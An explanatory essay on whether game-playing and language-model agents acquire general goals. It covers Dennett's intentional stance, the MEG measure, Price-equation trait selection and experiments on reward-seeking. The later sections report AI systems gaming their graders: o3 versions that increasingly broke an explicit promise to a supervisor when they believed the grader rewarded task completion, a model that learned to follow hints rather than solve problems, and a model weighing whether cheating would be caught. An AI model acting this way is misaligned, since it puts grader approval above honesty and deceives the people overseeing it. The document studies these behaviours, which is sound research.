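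The look-ahead found in Leela supports a weaker version of the 2019 argument, in which strong play encourages a network to calculate future moves. A tree search would also have to compare the results of different lines. Cruz's experiment with two lines is some evidence that Leela compares them, but it doesn't show that the network scores each line by its predicted result. Lin and colleagues found that Leela's top two moves usually depend on largely separate features, with an average overlap of 7%. Leela may analyze each move separately, or the low overlap may come from the design of the policy output, which computes each move's score from the squares the piece leaves and reaches.

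Leela's policy learned from search results, so it doesn't show what a network would learn from game results alone. Miłosz and colleagues write that all the strong chess networks of this kind learned by imitating a stronger teacher. Training on search results may have encouraged Leela's policy to look ahead, since looking ahead helps it predict the search's choice. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that built-in search could instead reduce the benefit of learning to search.

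### From planning to an aim

Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, which shows that it plans over moves but not what the plans are for. A network that only predicts a strong player's next move would also benefit from working out the moves that follow. *Chessformer* (2026) uses the same design for a network that plays strongly without search and for another that predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy. Look-ahead alone therefore wouldn't show whether a network had learned to play strongly or to predict another player's moves.

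The experiments also don't test how the network responds to a change of opponent. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so in any given position it assigns the same move probabilities whether it faces a beginner or a champion. This is not a disadvantage if it plays perfectly, but it can't learn during a game that a particular opponent falls for traps.

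If the rules changed, a result that usually wins could lose. Suppose a Go network has trained only with a komi of 7.5, so the first player needs a lead of at least 8 points on the board to win. If komi rises to 20.5, that player needs at least 21. A network that has learned to secure an 8-point lead would protect a 10-point lead and lose, even if it planned many moves ahead.

Changing komi would be a fair test only if the network could detect the change. KataGo trained with varying komi, so researchers could try values well outside its training range. They would have to turn off the search, because programmers could otherwise supply the new aim by changing how the search scores finished games. If the network played the risky moves needed to win under the new komi, that would be better evidence of a general aim of winning than look-ahead alone.

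## When does attributing a goal predict what such an agent will do?

An observer who doesn't know how a network calculates its moves may still be able to predict them by assuming that the agent has a goal and will act sensibly to achieve it. We predict other people this way all the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the method also works for chess programs, and that its success is reason enough to use it.

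### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances a person can take to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, they would trace the electrical signals through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, they would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, they would assume that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information about the game, and then work out the most rational move.

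Dennett thinks it doesn't matter whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because calling them something else wouldn't change the predictions. The best stance depends on what the observer needs. The computer's opponent may do best with the intentional stance, and the person repairing it with the physical one.

Intentional predictions can go wrong if the observer is mistaken about the agent's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the observer is too weak a player to find the best one. The last problem is routine with superhuman programs. An amateur who assumes that KataGo is trying to win can predict who will probably win the game, but little about where the next stone will go. Intentional predictions also assume that the agent is well designed, so they fail where the design has a weakness. For example, the same amateur wouldn't predict that KataGo will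 leave a ring of its stones to be captured.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the intentional stance, which predicts behavior by attributing goals and beliefs, increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. But mathematicians still lack definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure either one.

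### Does a goal have to be represented?

Some philosophers think that attributing beliefs or goals to an agent should also tell us something about what is inside it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses a remark Dennett heard from a chess programmer, who said that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated that aim.

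Cummins doubts that this program thinks anything about its queen. If it contains the instruction "early in the game, move the queen out", it executes that rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. It can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning or drop it if the evidence goes against it, as a program that represented the rule could.

Cummins also imagines a program with no such instruction. Its tactics are meant to control the center of the board, but good opponents all respond in similar ways that force it to bring out its queen early to protect its knights. Cummins writes that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal. Similarly, in self-play, a pattern that looks like an agent's goal may come from how two copies respond to each other, and may disappear against an opponent with a different style.

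People can agree on every prediction about an agent and still disagree about whether it has a goal. On Dennett's view, a fixed list of moves that always wins at a small version of Hex has the goal of winning if attributing that goal is a useful way to predict its moves, but others would say it has no goal because it doesn't represent one. Dennett's view is easier to test. But if a network does represent a goal and uses it to choose moves, we have a reason to expect successful predictions to continue in new situations.

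### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. An agent that pursues U might be more or less competent, so the method considers every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each one, it takes the policy that achieves this average while otherwise being as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

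π_β(a | s) = exp(β · U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · U(s, a′))

where s is what the agent observes, U(s, a) is the average utility of action a, and the sum covers all available actions a′. The rationality level β sets how strongly utility affects the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

The method then finds the β that best predicts what the agent actually does, and compares this prediction with a random guess among the n available actions:

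MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. If the agent makes several decisions in a row, the method adds up the scores for those decisions, and each action's utility must include the value of later choices.

Suppose an agent has two moves in every match, one that wins (+1) and one that loses (−1), and it picks the winning move 90% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives the winning move a probability of 0.9. The average log probability of the agent's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693, so the score for the goal "win" is the difference, about 0.37 nats. The highest possible score with two actions is 0.69 nats.

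Suppose the agent plays this well only against familiar opponents and chooses at random against new ones, who make up half of its matches. Because the stakes are the same in every match, one shared β predicts the same chance of a winning move against every opponent. The best single prediction is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and the score for "win" falls to about 0.08.

A narrower goal, "beat familiar opponents", predicts the agent's moves better than "win" does. It assigns zero utility to every result against a new opponent, so it predicts random moves against new opponents and winning moves 90% of the time against familiar ones, which is how the agent plays. Its score is half of 0.37, or about 0.18. If the agent had also picked the winning move 90% of the time against new opponents, "win" would have scored 0.37 and the narrower goal would still have scored about 0.18.

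The scores depend heavily on which opponents the researchers sample, even though the agent's policy is the same in every row of this table:

| Share of new opponents | Winning moves overall | Score for "win" | Score for "beat familiar opponents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 86% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.003 | 0.04 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so an agent that always loses on purpose scores as high for "win" as one that always wins, although changing the sign would fix this.

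The score also depends on which candidate goals are considered. If they include goals about the agent's own actions, every policy that never randomizes gets the maximum score because, as Hubinger and colleagues noted, any behavior fits some objective. Restricting the candidates to goals about results avoids this, but a high score for "win" still can't rule out that the agent pursues a kind of position that usually wins. If the agent's moves affect who wins only through the final position on the board, some goal about final positions always scores at least as high as winning does.

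### Cyclic results and cyclic preferences

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the agents' goals aren't necessarily incoherent, because coherence depends on how each individual agent ranks outcomes. For example, if one player always plays rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, their results form a cycle, but each player could still prefer a win to a tie and a tie to a loss.

An agent with cyclic preferences prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If it is willing to pay a small fee for each swap, a trader can offer it three swaps that leave it with what it started with, minus three fees. Playing rock-paper-scissors does not in itself make an agent vulnerable to this.

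Choices that look cyclic can still serve a single goal. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors must choose from the same two moves. A player who wants to win picks paper when the options are rock and paper, scissors when they are paper and scissors, and rock when they are scissors and rock. These choices go in a circle because each restriction also changes what the opponent can do. Paper can't lose if the only alternative is rock, but it can't win if the only alternative is scissors. To find truly cyclic preferences, researchers would have to offer the agent three fixed outcomes, two at a time, and keep everything else the same, including the opponent.

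### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Some of the ambiguity in this problem is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and both versions have the same MEG. A reward that is the same for every outcome fits any behavior, since every policy maximizes it, but it doesn't help predict behavior and has a MEG of zero.

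The ambiguity is more serious when the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs either. An agent that always plays paper might expect rock and want to win, or expect scissors and want to lose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat and to avoid danger, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions, but with a language model we often have to guess both its goals and its beliefs.

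Attributing convenient beliefs to an agent can also make it impossible to refute the claim that it has a particular goal. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, we first revise what we think the agent knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later doubt that it is rational. If we explain each of KataGo's losses by giving it a new false belief, "KataGo wants to win" will fit every game it plays. A false belief is worth attributing only if it also predicts games we haven't yet seen, as "rings of stones are safe" does.

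Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for agents that choose the best action according to their internal model of the world. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one turns out for ordinary patients. It must then treat patients whose blood pressure is held at a set level by another drug. Two different internal models fit everything the system has done so far, but they lead to different choices for these new patients.

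With no data, one treatment's expected advantage over the other could be anything from −1 to 1. Data from the earlier behavior narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still isn't enough to determine the choice. If the system pursues a substitute for health, and we know only that the substitute is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the patient is healthy, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82.

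Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range further, but that its behavior rules out nothing if the agent knows only that something has changed and not how. A new opponent also changes the environment, so watching an agent play many kinds of opponents should help predict how it will play the next one. However, these results assume that a single model of the world guides all the agent's choices, which may not be true of an agent that acts out of habit.

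### Four tests for a self-play agent

The agent may be trying to beat any opponent, trying to beat the opponents it trained with, or acting only from a mix of habits. The table shows what each possibility predicts in four tests.

| Test | Winning against anyone | Beating its training opponents | A mix of habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out opponents of similar strength | Plays to beat the newcomer, adjusting if it can | Plays moves that would beat its old opponents | Depends on which habits the newcomer triggers |
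| Freshly trained exploiter | Drops a losing line if it can learn during the match | Keeps using moves that would beat its old opponents | Repeats moves that may not suit any opponent |
| Weak opponents | Punishes strange mistakes | Punishes mistakes its old opponents also made | Punishes mistakes that happen to fit a habit |
| Changed winning condition | Changes its play against everybody | Changes its play against old opponents only | Keeps playing for the old result |

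No single test separates all three. Held-out opponents are most useful for telling a general goal from a narrow one. Changing the winning condition can distinguish the narrow goal from habits, as long as the agent plays some matches against its old opponents. For example, researchers could tell an agent that the lower score now wins. If it starts losing points on purpose against familiar opponents, it isn't just repeating habits that used to raise its score. As with changing komi in Go, the agent has to be able to detect the new rule.

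Wins against weak opponents are poor evidence of any goal, because many policies would win. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world. When they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policy's score for pursuing that goal fell, because the area had become easier to reach. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, which fitted a narrower goal. A weak opponent is more useful if it makes a mistake that strong players never make and the researchers check whether the agent exploits it.

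An agent that lacks skill could fail any of these tests whatever its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by asking how much of its ability an agent uses:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is what the agent could achieve by making full use of its abilities, estimated by testing the necessary skills separately. If random play wins 10% of games, the agent's skills should be enough to win 80%, and it actually wins 45%, then GD is (45 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 0.5.

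Researchers tested how fully eight language models available in early 2025 used their abilities in tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Most models scored below 1, the score for full use, often because they took too few measurements. Researchers could test a game-playing agent by showing it positions from its lost games one at a time and recording how often it finds a winning move. An agent that finds these moves in isolation but not during a match has the skill but isn't using it.

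To compare explanations of the agent's behavior fairly, researchers should write down each one's predictions before the matches and score them on opponents they didn't use to develop them. Otherwise, a list of habits will always look best, because researchers can add a habit to explain each surprise.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) shows how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

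A goal can always be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can separate some of these goals. For example, AlphaGo tended to give up points when it was far ahead, which is evidence that it favored the chance of winning over the margin. But no finite set of experiments can separate every possible goal, so any result depends on which candidate goals the researchers chose.

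Competition raises a further difficulty, because MEG assumes that an agent's surroundings don't reason about the agent. If two mice are racing for the same cheese and one turns away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or just can't smell the cheese well. What each should do depends on what the other is thinking, and the calculations quickly become impractical. For a trained game-playing agent, researchers can avoid much of this by freezing its opponents, but the score then applies only to play against those frozen opponents.

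Rajcic and Søgaard are also skeptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can do the same job. But these networks only sorted points into groups and had nothing to pursue over time, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that plan.

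In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for signs of goal-directedness in a network's activations instead of its weights. They fine-tuned copies of a language model on math problems, giving some copies feedback on every word fragment and others on only one random fragment per text. A classifier could identify from the activations which kind of feedback a copy had received, even for copies trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because linking the trace to goals requires assuming that sparse feedback makes a model more goal-directed.

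Dennett had already answered the worry that belief is "in the eye of the beholder" in *The intentional stance*, where he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that if they never thought of people as having beliefs and desires, they would miss objective patterns in human behavior that are visible only from the intentional stance. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of reality this gives to beliefs. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which some critics find obviously fictional and others obviously real. An engineer can use a crane's center of gravity to calculate whether the crane will tip over without deciding which critics are right.

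Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions, so there is less disagreement than their paper's title suggests. Researchers who agree on the opponents, the available actions and the candidate goals should calculate the same MEG for the same policy, but they can't use the measure to choose those opponents, actions or goals.

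### Combining behavior with internal evidence

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behavior and the internal activity of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked the model, which could see the whole grid, to move through grids with walls to a goal square. They gave it the goal in written instructions, so they could check how well a known goal predicted its moves.

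The model's moves were less accurate in larger grids and with denser walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. 97% of the model's moves were still the best ones for reaching the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who assumed only the stated goal would predict most moves correctly but miss the pattern in the mistakes.

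Next, they trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model sometimes moved sensibly towards a goal that it had located incorrectly. But some of these matches would happen by chance, because up to two of the four directions can be equally good in an open grid. Overall, the reconstructed grid predicted the model's moves with 82.5% accuracy, compared with about 87% for the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the reconstruction may have done worse because they reduced a blurry internal map to a single best guess about where the model and the goal were.

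They also tried to change the model's behavior with activation patching, replacing its activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions used for the reconstruction had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and then only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. The reconstructed map therefore doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its moves. It would be much better evidence if editing only the stored location of the goal made the model walk to the new square.

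## Does more varied training favor a more general goal?

One hypothesis is that more varied training makes an agent more likely to acquire a general goal. A habit that beats only one kind of opponent should become more common while the agent faces that opponent and less common when the opponent changes, but a strategy that works against every opponent should keep becoming more common.

### How a trait spreads during training

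In evolutionary biology, the Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a model in training.

Let x be a situation and a what the agent does in it. P(x, a) is the probability of that pair before a training update, and P′(x, a) is its probability afterward. The score s(x, a) measures how much of some trait the pair shows, such as 1 if the agent attacks early and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level is the average score:

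T = Σ P(x, a) · s(x, a)

Now let ω = P′/P be the factor by which the update multiplies each pair's probability. If the update creates no behavior that previously had zero probability, the new level is

T′ = Σ P′ · s = Σ P · ω · s

The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update. Subtracting T therefore gives

T′ − T = average(ω · s) − average(ω) · average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

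This covariance is positive when behavior that shows the trait tends to become more likely. If a pair's score also changes, by Δs, the equation has a second term, the average of ω · Δs. That term is zero for any trait an observer can score from the situation and action alone. It matters for traits measured inside a network, because a signal that represented winning before an update may represent something slightly different afterward.

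Suppose half of an agent's behavior shows a habit that works well against its current opponents. An update multiplies the probability of that behavior by 1.2 and the probability of all other behavior by 0.8. The covariance between the habit and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the habit's share rises to 0.6. The opponents then adapt, and the next update multiplies the habit's probability by 0.833 and that of all other behavior by 1.25, which returns the habit's share to 0.5.

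A second trait, which works against both kinds of opponent, also starts with a share of one half. The first update raises its share to 0.6. If the second update favors it as strongly, multiplying its share by 1.154 and the remaining share by 0.769, its share rises to 0.69.

| Updates so far | Share of the habit | Share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 69% |
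| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |

An agent that trains against both kinds of opponent at once gets a similar result without the swings, because the habit's gains and losses cancel within each update.

The hypothesis depends on how quickly opponents change. If they stay the same for 20 updates instead of one, each update multiplies the habit's odds by 1.5, and the agent ends up doing something else in only about one in 3,300 choices. By the time the opponents adapt, the agent may rarely try an alternative, and training can reinforce an alternative only when the agent tries it.

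For varied training to favor a more general goal, there also has to be a strategy that works against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, no move beats every opponent, and choosing randomly among the three with equal probability only breaks even on average, so varying the opponents can't give any strategy a steady advantage. The hypothesis is more plausible for games with a large transitive part, where some improvements help against almost every opponent.

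The Price equation doesn't establish any of this by itself. It is an identity, so it holds for every update that meets its assumptions, and calculating ω requires the model from after the update. The equation can therefore explain why a trait has spread, but predicting which traits will spread requires a further assumption about which behavior training will reinforce.

### Traits that training doesn't reward

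A trait can spread without contributing to the agent's success if it tends to occur alongside something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking." In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, they gave every action a hidden quality that determined its reward and a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

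They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint naming one option, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

To measure how much the hints influenced the model, the researchers used 512 other questions and gave each two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint named it with how often it chose that same answer when the hint named another wrong answer. A model that ignored hints would score zero. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured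 change in each run.

The result shows that training for correct answers can produce a model that doesn't simply pursue them. Following a fairly reliable hint was an easy way to get the reward, so training reinforced the habit even though the reward wasn't based on following hints. Self-play could similarly reinforce a habit such as copying a common opening.

Each run used one level of hint accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of variety. A simple extension would alternate between periods when hints are usually right and periods when they are usually wrong. If the hypothesis is correct, the model's tendency to follow hints should rise and fall, while its tendency to work out the answer should keep growing. If the model could see its recent rewards, it might instead learn to use them to judge whether to trust hints. That would be a more general strategy than trusting or ignoring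 every hint.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

Much of the recent work on this question concerns language models that might learn to pursue reward itself. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing the grader (the process that scores the model's work) and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. An agent that spun in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for example if it considers cheating on a coding test but doesn't because it decides the grader would catch it.

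Reward-seeking is a candidate for a very general goal, because the same reasoning about what the grader wants could help with many different tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when it would spread. On a given task, let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, g its average score when it does, and h its average score when it relies on habits specific to that task. Its overall average is

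R = p · g + (1 − p) · h

If training follows the gradient of R, the log-odds of reasoning about reward rise at a rate of p(1 − p)(g − h). The habits also improve, at a rate proportional to how often the model uses them. Suppose p is 1%, g is 0.6, h is 0.4, and everything learns at the same basic speed. The log-odds of p then rise at about 0.002, and those of h at about 0.24. The habits catch up while p is still about 1%, and reasoning about reward then has no advantage.

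Now suppose the model trains on 1,000 similar tasks, and that learning to reason about reward on one task fully transfers to the others while habits don't transfer. The log-odds of p then rise 1,000 times as fast, and the model reasons about reward more than half the time before h has risen much above 0.43.

*Physics of RL* finds that the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to win, and that this relationship is nearly a straight line on log-log axes. Simulations with tasks that differed from one another showed a similar pattern. But the result depends on the assumptions about transfer. If habits transferred better than reasoning about reward, adding tasks could favor the habits instead.

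The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, the model assumes that getting better at a task through habits doesn't make reasoning about reward any more effective. A reader also objected that the model doesn't account for effort. If reasoning about reward takes effort and still requires skill at each task, training might favor using those skills directly.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

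Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is meant to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

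In that post's toy model, training continues until nothing more changes, so adding tasks also adds training. But variety could matter even if the total amount of training stayed the same. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 updates evenly among the tasks. With 10 tasks, 100 updates reinforce a habit that helps on only one task, but with 1,000 tasks, only one update does. All 1,000 updates reinforce a strategy that helps on every task, however many tasks there are. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model gave a learned search the same kind of advantage over rules for particular situations.

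Tests of the framework covered several training setups and models of different sizes. A successful test could mean only that the framework accounts correctly for changes in a trait, as the Price equation does. Testing whether more varied training favors a more general goal would require training runs that use the same amount of computation but different numbers of tasks.

### Evidence from o3 and Olmo 3

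A model that pursues its grader's approval will act the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behavior differed in line with what each believed the grader wanted. The researchers used training documents rather than the prompt to convey these preferences because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognize it as a test.

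The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
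|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes, more than earlier versions did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, neither of them a grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents.

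The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not on others. Their results also come from a single run, in which later versions had received more training. We can't tell from this what the same amount of training on fewer kinds of task would have done. The trend is therefore what we would expect if the hypothesis about variety were true, but it doesn't test that hypothesis.

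In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was one person's project during a training course, but it counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, and against Meinke's remark that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* could explain the difference if Olmo's tasks were less varied or if Olmo seldom reasoned about reward to begin with. But the toy model can fit either result with suitable numbers, so this explanation would be convincing only if somebody measured those quantities.

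### From graders to opponents

Højmark and colleagues' models, like those in the hint experiment, faced tasks and graders, not opponents. Applying these results to self-play is an inference that could be wrong for at least two reasons.

Opponents in self-play adapt to a model's weaknesses, while graders usually don't. Even a trait that has worked against every opponent so far gives the next one something to exploit. For example, the Go program KataGo judged groups of stones well until researchers trained an attacker to exploit its judgment. Nine rounds of attack and defense didn't make that judgment reliable, perhaps because the attackers varied too little, as all nine used rings of stones.

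The other is that self-play changes the opponents but usually keeps the same winning condition. If komi is always 7.5, a Go network that tries to win and one that tries to secure an 8-point lead could make the same moves against every opponent. Their behavior would have the same covariance with ω, so training against a million opponents wouldn't favor one over the other. Varied opponents can separate "win" from a substitute only if some of them create positions where the substitute leads to a loss. Varying the winning condition separates them more directly.

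### XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind varied the winning condition, the surroundings and the other players in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. It generated landscapes and objects automatically and combined simple conditions, such as being near a purple cube or out of an opponent's sight, into a huge number of games, some competitive and others cooperative. Each agent received its current goal as part of its input.

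The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training procedure kept choosing tasks suited to the agents' current abilities, and used population-based training to adjust how it chose them. In held-out tests, the agents earned some reward on almost every automatically generated task that was possible. They could also take part in hand-designed games kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent didn't know how to reach its goal, it often moved objects around until it happened on a rewarding arrangement.

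By comparison, the network in Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment learned to build a shelter around a cylinder no faster than a network that started from scratch. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects used different worlds, networks and amounts of training. XLand's worlds, games and players also changed together, so we can't tell from its results how much the changing opponents contributed.

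XLand's agents are best described as having acquired a general ability to pursue goals that someone gives them. If we change the goal from "be near the purple cube" to "be near the yellow sphere", the agent should go to the sphere. This is good evidence that its behavior depends on the stated goal and not only on habits tied to certain objects. But this ability doesn't give the agent a single objective of its own that stays the same from game to game, unless we count "achieve whatever goal the input specifies". That objective is a coherent goal by the definition used here, since it predicts behavior in games the agent hasn't seen, though only as far as the agent's skills allow.

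### Language models that play against themselves

With language models, researchers can look for transfer well beyond games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, by having it play text versions of simple zero-sum games against itself. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised its scores by 8.6% on math tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although the training included no math problems. Training the model to imitate 25,000 expert games produced a smaller gain. Adding tic-tac-toe and a negotiation game to the self-play helped further.

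Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents, including the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Self-play transferred better to the reasoning tests. They argue that a model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's particular weaknesses, but must keep improving its reasoning to beat an opponent that improves along with it.

That fits the hypothesis, but self-play also gives the model an even match throughout training, because its opponent is a copy of itself. A fixed opponent may be too strong at first and too weak later. To separate the benefit of even matches from that of variety, researchers could train one model against many styles of opponent and another against a single style, adjusting the opponents' strength so that both models win about half their games.

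In *MARS*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested transfer between games as well. They trained a similar model through self-play on several strategy games and reported improvements of up to 28.7% in held-out games. Results on held-out games tell us more about what an agent pursues than results on math problems do, because games have winners and losers.

Better results in new games or on math tests don't show that a model has a general goal. Liu and colleagues found that their model learned to calculate expected values and to work through cases one by one. Both skills help in poker and in math, and a model could use them for almost any purpose. A reader of *Physics of RL* similarly noted, about reward-seeking, that arithmetic transfers widely but isn't a goal.

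Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes training as both making rewarded behavior more skillful and strengthening the motivation behind it relative to the model's other motivations in that situation. These two effects can spread to new tasks at different rates. In the toy model's terms, training might raise g, the score the model gets when it reasons about reward, without making it reason that way often. A self-play agent might likewise become very good at planning but still use its plans to reach the kinds of positions that usually led to wins in training.

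Language models suit this test because researchers can explain a new winning condition to them in words. Researchers could train several copies of a model, some against one style of opponent and others against many, with equal computation and opponents of matched strength. Within each group, half the copies would always play to finish with the most chips, and half would play under rules that change from match to match. All the copies would then play both old and new opponents in a game won by the player with the fewest chips.

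If the copies that had met many styles started giving away chips against everybody, and those that had met only one style didn't, that would be direct evidence that varied opponents favor a more general goal. If only the copies trained with varied rules started giving away chips, the variety of winning conditions would matter more than the variety of opponents. The researchers would first have to check that each copy understood the new rule and could lose chips on purpose when asked. They would also need to give the original model the same test before any self-play, because it had already learned a great deal from human writing about games.
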